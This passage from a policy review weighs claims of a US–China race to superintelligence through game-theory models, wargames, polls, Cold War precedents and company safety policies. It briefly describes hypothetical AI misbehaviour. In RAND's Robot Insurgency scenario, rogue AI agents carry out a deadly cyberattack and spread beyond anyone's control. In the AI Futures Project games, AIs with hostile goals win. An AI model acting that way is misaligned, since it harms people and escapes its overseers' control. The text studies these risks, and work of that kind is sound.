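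A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins. σ works more like the opposite of *m*, the decisiveness of the race, because extra speed does less to decide the winner when σ is high.

When the gap is wider, the model can produce subversion, where the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses. American advocates of racing fear this outcome, with a careful United States and a reckless China. If the gap is 0.2, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. By racing while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard raises its own chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, which is worthwhile for it if *C* is below about 3.6. But the frontrunner still does better by pausing if *C* is above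 about 1.4. If it raced too, it would win more often, but the chance of catastrophe would rise from under 6 per cent to 15. So even if China were certain to race, that would not by itself mean the United States should race too.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology, the laggard is less reckless. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up before using the technology.

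### A worked example

The next example uses the same structure with simpler numbers, chosen for illustration and not taken from the paper's calibration. Two evenly matched countries compete. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and each loses *C* if there is a catastrophe. If one races and the other pauses, the racer wins 90 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. As before, a racer's victory ends in catastrophe 15 per cent of the time and a pauser's never does.

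A country that races against a pauser therefore wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with probability 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| A country's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| Race | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.765 − 0.135*C* is more than 0.5, that is, if *C* is below about 1.96. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 0.425 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.1 − 0.135*C*, that is, if *C* is below about 21.7. The second limit is much higher because pausing while the rival races does little for safety. The rival still wins 90 per cent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to 13.5 per cent.

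Below 1.96, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 21.7, each does better by pausing whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best by copying what it expects the other to do.

How confident a country must be that its rival is racing before it should race too depends on *C*:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Race if the chance that the rival is racing is above |
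|---|---|
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 99% |

### How a belief can start a race

Suppose that both governments put *C* at 10, and that each would pause if it expected the other to. Speeches and leaked briefings then convince Washington that there is a 90 per cent chance China is racing, so Washington's best choice is to race. Beijing notices the new data centres, and its best choice becomes racing too. Each country's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about −1.1, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 15 per cent. Washington's initially false belief has become true, and Chinese behaviour now provides evidence for it.

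In the middle range, the belief that a rival is racing is enough to produce a race, even if neither government reasons badly or wishes the other harm. This supplies the mechanism missing from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning about race rhetoric. The warning does not apply outside that range. Governments will race whatever anyone says about China if they think catastrophe would be less than about twice as bad as victory would be good, and race talk should not persuade them to race if they think it would be more than about 22 times as bad.

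Whether it is worse to trust a rival that races or to suspect one that would have paused depends on *C*. At *C* = 10, a country that pauses while its rival races ends up 0.175 worse off than if it had raced too. A country that races when its rival would have paused loses 1.085, about six times as much. At *C* = 3, however, trusting a racer does twice as much harm as wrongly suspecting a pauser. Assuming the worst about China is therefore prudent only for someone who thinks a catastrophe would not be very much worse than defeat.

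It is harder to reassure a rival than to make it suspicious. Even a country that intends to race wants its rival to pause, because the racing country would then be more likely to win and slightly less likely to suffer a catastrophe. It therefore has good reason to promise restraint, and its rival has little reason to believe the promise without evidence.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in races that unfold over time. They model two companies, each of which suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, even two sensible companies race until disaster, which is certain to arrive. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, the chance that two sensible companies race forever becomes very small. Being able to see quickly that a rival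 has stopped usually helps, but it also tempts each company to wait for the other to stop first. At intermediate trust, a little more transparency can therefore make an early stop impossible, while much more can make it possible again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), their next paper, varies the danger instead of the trust. In its model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading company gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and companies can keep pace with safety research. In the middle, companies may either race or keep pace. The worked example has the same three zones, although the two models differ in almost every detail, so the middle zone is unlikely to result from the particular numbers chosen. Restraint is harder to sustain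 if companies can hide their newest models for a while, as they do now. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the players in both papers are profit-maximising firms.

### What the models leave out

Every payoff in these games is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If a racer's victory led to catastrophe 1.5 per cent of the time instead of 15, the boundaries in the worked example would move from 1.96 and 21.7 to about 29 and 262, and many more governments would race regardless. If racing raised a country's chance of beating a pauser to only 60 per cent instead of 90, pausing would always be better once *C* was above about 0.4. Nobody knows either probability, so the models can show what would have to be true for the real contest to be a trust dilemma, but not that it is one.

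The two countries may also disagree about the risks and rewards, although Abraham and colleagues assume that they agree. If Beijing put *C* at 1 and Washington put it at 10, Beijing would race whatever Washington did, and Washington, seeing this, would race too. Between evenly matched rivals, one government that takes the danger lightly is enough to start a race. What leaders think about the risk therefore matters as much as what they think about each other. Roussel and colleagues argue from expert warnings and opinion polls that concern is rising.

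Treating each country as a single player is a larger simplification. A president facing an election may value a quick success more than the country should. In both countries companies build the models, and a company may race for customers while its government would rather wait. The worked example has no companies, so it cannot show whether Beijing could make DeepSeek pause or Washington could restrain several rival laboratories at once. The Oxford model suggests that extra competitors would usually raise the risk of catastrophe.

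In the two-country games described so far, neither side can check what the other is doing, and a pause that nobody can verify may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds inspection to a game in which two governments secretly choose whether to pause or advance. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing whatever the other does, as in any prisoner's dilemma. Each country will pay no more for verification than it gains from a joint pause compared with a race.

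What verification must achieve depends on which dilemma the countries face. In a trust dilemma, inspectors only have to assure each side that the other has paused, since neither wants to cheat if the other has paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would still gain by cheating, so inspectors have to catch cheating early enough for others to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a successful breakout cannot be reversed or punished afterward.

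## Games and surveys: how people act and judge when told there is a race

Game theorists assume that governments know their payoffs and choose the best reply to a rival. Other researchers have had people play the governments, usually around a table for a few hours, and watched what they did. Pollsters have asked ordinary Americans about similar choices, and in one experiment varied what respondents read about China before answering. Players and respondents bear none of the consequences of their choices, and few will ever make such decisions in office, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what Xi or Trump would do.

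### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, players use cards and dice and act as the American and Chinese governments or as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It concludes that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Poor cybersecurity and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

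The facilitators' experience is good evidence that players readily race and readily bargain under these rules. It is weaker evidence of how often each happens, because people remember dramatic sessions best. Several people who wrote the paper had also helped design the game.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives the game too much credit when it says the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The designers of any such game have to decide beforehand how much speed a team gains by neglecting safety and how likely a neglected AI is to cause a disaster. If they decide, for example, that a hurried AI fails whenever a six-sided die lands on 1 to 4, two thirds of the games that a hurried AI wins will end in catastrophe, however well the players understand the danger. A game can teach its designers more about whether players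 believe each other's promises and how they react when a rival pulls ahead, because the designers have less control over these things.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs shorter exercises about crises that advanced AI might cause. Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players each. RAND's later *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

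In a typical session, the players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, debate the options and recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they debate again. Nobody plays China, because the scenario fixes what Beijing has done. Girven describes the purpose of these exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". Each session ends with advice to the president, so the exercises don't measure how often racing or catastrophe occurs.

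The scenario closest to the race claim is called Two Moonshots. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about 25 times as large as the national AI fund that Chinese state investors actually set up in January 2025. In the second half, an American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for help.

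*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs. Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give the companies secret government data. These measures resemble what AI companies have asked Washington for. Players reacted differently to the news of a Chinese crash programme. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

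Players who thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits the formal models. But these were the players' own beliefs, not ones RAND assigned at random, so some other difference between the players, such as their profession, might explain both their beliefs and their advice.

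RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario begins when a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. In another *Infinite Potential* report, covering four runs of the scenario, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down computer networks.

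The players thought it would be very hard to do both. A government that expects hostility from China might therefore respond to a real loss of control by mobilising against the country whose help it needs most. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

The four runs had 50 players between them. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of people with government experience. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added people from national security agencies, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom earlier invitees or its own experts recommended. That is a sensible way to find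 informed players, but it probably produces a group that takes AGI more seriously than the average cabinet would. (Several of RAND's donors, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, are prominent funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.)

The number of sessions matters more than the number of players, because people in the same room influence one another. If 60 per cent of all such groups would make a certain choice, all six groups in a series would still make it about 5 per cent of the time (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). Even a unanimous result from Two Moonshots would therefore have left considerable doubt about how other groups would choose. An *Infinite Potential* report on AI and biological threats (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten sessions with 119 participants, so RAND could run a longer series on racing too.

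### The AI Futures Project's games

Players in RAND's exercises face a crisis that has already happened, while those in exercises run by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, play through the intelligence explosion. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025 after about 25 tabletop exercises. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a lead of three to nine months. It wants to beat both its American competitors and China's leading developer, DeepCent, and it concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research.

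In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months of the forecast, and in every round the AI became more capable, including at training its successors. An intelligence explosion was therefore built into the game, and the players could argue only about what to do during it.

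In some sessions, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a set that includes loyal goals, hostile ones and mixtures of the two. Other players then have to decide how far to trust it. The random draw is a reasonable way to represent real uncertainty about an AI's goals, but the share of games ending in disaster depends partly on how many hostile goals the organisers put in the set.

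The organisers can also change the characters of the governments. In one session they made the American government far more competent, and more worried about extinction, than they expect it to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another they gave those qualities to China's leaders, who also refused to accept American dominance, while the other players behaved as expected. The AIs won easily, partly because China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions are too few to show how often either outcome would occur, but in these two the outcome depended on which government took the danger seriously.

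This evidence is also partly circular. The early exercises helped shape *AI 2027*, and later players start from its forecast, which already includes a close race with China. If most of them race, that is not independent support for the forecast.

### An experiment from 2018

Unlike games, survey experiments can isolate the effect of telling people there is a race. Researchers assign people at random to read different texts, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the texts. The best-known experiment on an AI race between the United States and China is in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018.

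One group read that military and technology leaders wanted America to invest much more to stay ahead of China. Another read about the dangers of an arms race, a third read an appeal to humanity's common interest, and a control group read none of these arguments. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of America's advantages.

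On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. The two answers were almost uncorrelated, so people who supported one policy were not much less likely to support the other. The texts people read barely changed their opinions. Those who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed clearly more with cooperation than with military investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally.

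This modestly supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning about race rhetoric. The text urging America to stay ahead did not greatly increase support for racing, though reading one short text is much weaker exposure than years of speeches and headlines. The experiment could also have missed small effects. With about 500 people in each group, two groups' answers to a yes-or-no question have to differ by roughly six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

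The experiment also took place more than four years before ChatGPT and concerned military AI, so it did not test the claim that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. An experiment on that claim would have to vary whether the rival appears to be building superintelligence, then ask people whether they would support a pause. It would also have to ask Chinese respondents about America, because in a trust dilemma each side's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do.

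### Polls on speed and safety

Ordinary polls present the choice between speed and caution more directly, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In 2024 *TIME* reported a poll from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution on AI. Gallup ran a poll in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the privately funded successor to Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published a poll on the pace of AI.

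| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, first question | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, or moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI" | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
| AI Policy Institute, second question | Using America's lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and testing, or building it as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage | 50% to 23% for restrictions |
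| Gallup | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| AP-NORC | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Between the two AI Policy Institute questions, support for the cautious answer fell from 75 to 50 per cent when the alternative was to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. This suggests that mentioning China matters, but the rest of the wording changed too, so the poll cannot isolate the effect. The first question made caution sound like a defence against America's enemies, which would attract people who worry about China. In the second, the cautious option had America using its lead to restrain every other country, which some supporters of racing might like. Even so, twice as many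 people chose that option as chose to race.

Gallup's question did not mention China or any other rival. About four in five respondents in the same survey also thought it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, many Americans want both safety and an advantage over China. A poll that forces them to choose shows which they would give up first, but only under the conditions its wording describes.

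### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

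James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, quickly objected that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. He pointed to the plans for superintelligence that Alibaba's Eddie Wu had described the month before. This is a strong objection to a ban that binds only American companies, but the statement did not limit the ban to one country, so the dispute is largely about whether China would join.

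The institute's own poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. This did not settle that dispute, because someone can hold the majority view and still oppose an American ban that China ignores. The institute was also campaigning for the policy its poll supported, although the majority is too large for a slight bias in the wording to explain.

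Roussel and colleagues cite as corroboration a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. That poll measured belief in a danger, not support for a ban. Roussel and colleagues also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and report that about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause at the time. These polls alone cannot support their argument that concern is rising, because showing a trend requires asking the same question at different dates.

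The AP-NORC figure of 64 per cent matches the institute's by coincidence, since the two polls measured different things. Majorities of both parties told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so a president could expect plenty of support for negotiating a joint slowdown with Beijing. The president could also appeal to many of the same people by refusing to slow down alone, because someone who dislikes the pace of AI may dislike falling behind China even more.

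## History: earlier races, real and imagined

Governments have acted on their beliefs about rivals' technology, and historians can now compare those beliefs with what the rivals were doing. Americans at various times feared that Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan were beating them to an important technology. They also once underestimated a rival, when the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after promising to give them up. These four cases are too few to show how often such beliefs are wrong, but they show how the mistakes arose and what followed.

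### The German atomic bomb

Scientists in Germany first split uranium in 1938, and able physicists such as Werner Heisenberg still worked there. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead in building an atomic bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as capable and well informed as his own. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

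The Germans knew roughly what the Americans knew. But in 1942 they concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They carried on with modest research into reactors. So the Americans sped up to beat a rival that was dropping out and did not realize the Americans were racing.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this conclusion as final while any doubt remained. The Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers, then followed the armies into Europe to look for a German bomb.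 In November 1944 it found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, noted that the discovery came eight months before the first American test, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The project continued partly because Groves wanted certainty, which he got only when the Allies seized the German scientists and equipment in spring 1945. By then it also served the war against Japan, where Roosevelt's science adviser had discussed using the bomb as early as June 1943. In Wellerstein's account, the bomb gradually changed from a deterrent against a German bomb into a weapon to use first, against a country with no bomb of its own. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear there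 was no race with Germany.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would have.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
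| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

The agencies' last estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), relied largely on photographs from the new Corona satellites. Even that estimate was somewhat high, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960.

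Before they had satellite photographs, American analysts could not see most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. They reasoned, correctly, that a lack of firm evidence did not prove there were none. They based their estimates instead on what Soviet factories could produce and what they thought Soviet leaders would want. But in about 1958 those leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. The photographs did support the analysts' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could reach Europe.

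The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, made some of the highest estimates. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), it predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 200 missiles by mid-1961. The CIA predicted 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 50. John F. Kennedy used the high figures in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made them more believable by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

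Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, found within weeks of taking office in 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. He recalled in a WGBH interview, *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that the United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300. He thought the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

America built up its missile force anyway. One general wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles and the head of the Air Force wanted 3,000, while a White House adviser thought perhaps 400 would do. McNamara ordered 1,000. In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, he wrote that if the most likely estimates of Soviet forces were right, America would have "substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack. He later explained that he had planned for the "most probable worst case" because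 new missiles took five to seven years to deploy. Congress was also pressing him to buy more.

By the time of McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), America had 1,000 Minuteman launchers on land and 656 missile launchers in submarines. He conceded in the speech that America would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one. America's false belief about Soviet plans had helped to produce the large Soviet missile force that Americans had feared, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

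### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1981 the Japanese government announced a plan to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. In 1983 the American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which presented the project as Japan's "computer challenge to the world". Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that Japan had the more modest aim of breaking its habit of copying foreign science and contributing its own share.

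Western governments and companies responded with programmes of their own. *Project START* lists Alvey in Britain, ESPRIT in Europe and MCC, a research consortium of American companies. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, went further with a plan for "machine intelligence" that it expected to cost about $600 million over five years. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. It also predicted that defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because people would be too slow.

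The plan's summary doesn't mention Japan. But Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reports that DARPA's director linked the programme both to President Reagan's military build-up and to Congress's worries about Japanese technology. Fear of Japan seems to have helped DARPA win support for research it also wanted for military reasons.

Japan did have a large project and wanted to lead in computing, as Americans believed, but they overestimated how much it would achieve. The Japanese project ended in 1992 without producing the machines it had promised. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and did not achieve machine intelligence either, although it produced some useful technology. Its managers dropped the weakest parts of the program and renamed the rest "high performance computing".

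This race did little harm, mainly because neither country could build what it wanted. That is little reassurance today, because AI models can already hold conversations, write software and do much of the work of AI research.

### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. Around 1973 they set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

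Western governments had suspicions about the programme but did not grasp its scale. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which some leading American scientists found plausible. Western intelligence agencies learned much more in 1989, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

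A false belief about a rival helped sustain this programme too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed America was also secretly making biological weapons. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no such programme. His superiors had good reason to encourage the belief, since it justified their budgets and the breach of the treaty.

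The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons for almost twenty years while America held back, yet it never dominated America. So a country that stops first does not always lose to its rival. But America still had nuclear weapons, and Nixon had given up biological ones partly because he thought nuclear deterrence made them unnecessary. The case is little help in predicting what would happen if America gave up a technology that could defeat nuclear deterrence.

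### Why people exaggerate foreign threats

The political scientist Jack Snyder explained this kind of exaggeration in *Myths of Empire* (1991), a study of why great powers from imperial Germany to the Cold War superpowers expanded too far. A few groups, such as a navy and its shipbuilders, gain a great deal from an arms programme, while taxpayers each lose only a little, so the groups that gain have more reason to campaign. They also know more than outsiders about weapons and foreign forces, which makes their warnings hard to check. They often support one another's programmes, so a country can end up arming more than any one group wanted. After repeating their warnings for years, leaders may come to believe them. Snyder thought open debate in democracies limited the damage, because the people who paid could find out more and object.

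Rendall and colleagues cite Snyder when they compare today's AI lobbying to earlier exaggerations of foreign threats. Snyder's account explains the missile gap well, since the Air Force had secret information and a budget to protect. It also fits Biopreparat, whose managers worked in a country where almost nobody could contradict them about America. It fits Compton less well, because he had privileged knowledge of his own project but none of Germany's, so his warning came mostly from imagining what he would have done in the Germans' place. Heads of AI companies are in much the same position when they talk about China's plans.

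None of this makes a particular warning false. An official who warned in 1980 of a huge Soviet biological weapons programme might have wanted a bigger budget and still been right.

### What the cases support

A mistaken belief about a rival can cause a build-up, as belief in the missile gap did, and the build-up can continue after officials discover the mistake. Groves and McNamara each learned that the rival was weaker than Americans had feared, but by then their programmes had other supporters and purposes. Governments therefore need to check such a belief before they fund a programme based on it. Congress can still do this before funding the AGI Manhattan Project that one of its commissions proposed in 2024.

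A rival can have a secret programme even when there is no public evidence of one, as the Soviet biological programme showed. How much a lack of evidence should lower an analyst's estimate depends on how likely a search would be to find a programme if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival has a secret programme. If a search would find such a programme 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If it would find one only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent.

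British intelligence had good reason to treat the absence of large German plants as strong evidence against a German bomb project, because such a project needed them. Western analysts could infer much less about Soviet biological weapons, because an anthrax factory looks much like a vaccine factory. A Chinese drive to build superintelligence would fall in between, because outsiders could see its data centres but not what the chips inside were doing. The lack of evidence for such a drive is therefore some evidence against it, but doesn't rule it out.

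### Where the comparison with AI fails

Governments ran or paid for most of the work in these four cases, so they could slow it by cutting funding. McNamara, for example, bought a third of the missiles the head of the Air Force wanted. Private companies now pay for most American AI research. Four of them planned to spend, in 2026 alone, about 650 times the extra money DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in ten years. Even if the US government learned that China was not racing, those companies would still be racing one another, and the government would need laws or agreements to slow them down.

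AI developers can also copy one another much faster than weapons builders could. Even with the help of spies, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after America did, but Chinese developers have recently matched American models within four to eight months. American restraint might therefore slow Chinese progress, although the Soviet biological weapons programme did not slow when America ended its own.

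The largest difference from earlier races is the risk of losing control of the AI. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, made this point in *Time* in May 2023 under the title "AI is not an arms race". A country can hope to win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of a race to build advanced AI may be the AI itself, so the country that finishes first could lose along with everyone else. Grace compares this race to a crowd crossing thin ice towards riches on the far shore. Everyone might get across by walking carefully, but one person running could break the ice under them all.

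Nuclear weapons could also have destroyed the country that first built them, but normally only if somebody fired them. The closest precedents for Grace's worry are accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk, where a Soviet weapon killed Soviet citizens, and a fear from early in the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the physicists checked again before the first test. They could do this because they understood the reactions involved. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate whether they could control a superintelligence.

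## Safety decisions: has the race claim changed what companies and governments do?

Competition has led AI companies to weaken some of their safety promises, but the clauses that allow this refer to competitors in general, not China specifically. American officials mention China much more often when they oppose rules on AI, usually to support decisions they had other reasons to make. Fear of China has most clearly led companies to guard their models more closely, which makes some disasters less likely.

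### Five ways a race could add danger

Rendall and colleagues warn that striving to reach AGI first could start a "race to the bottom" on safety. That could happen in five ways:

- Less testing: a developer releases a model before anyone has found its dangerous abilities.
- Less safety research: a company moves people and computing power from alignment to making models more capable.
- More secrecy: outsiders, and even most employees, cannot check work they know nothing about.
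- Weaker rules: a government drops or refuses rules that might slow its own companies.
- Less cooperation: governments and companies stop sharing warnings and will not negotiate limits.

All of these can happen without a race between countries. Companies that compete for customers have reason to rush their tests, and politicians who dislike regulation will oppose it whatever China does. A decision is therefore evidence that the race claim had an effect only if the people who made it would probably have decided differently if they hadn't believed that China was racing.

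### Company promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company would handle models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient.

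One clause lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

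The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. If terrorists can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with the same weakness adds little danger. But each model that might escape control is a separate source of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two carelessly developed models each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The second then raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out an exception here, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition is met. It is also easy to stay more protective than a rival with hardly any safeguards.

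The clause does not specify a country. A Chinese open-weight model could easily trigger it, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, but a careless American company could trigger it too.

Anthropic's change went further. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The promise had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a "rogue state" developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

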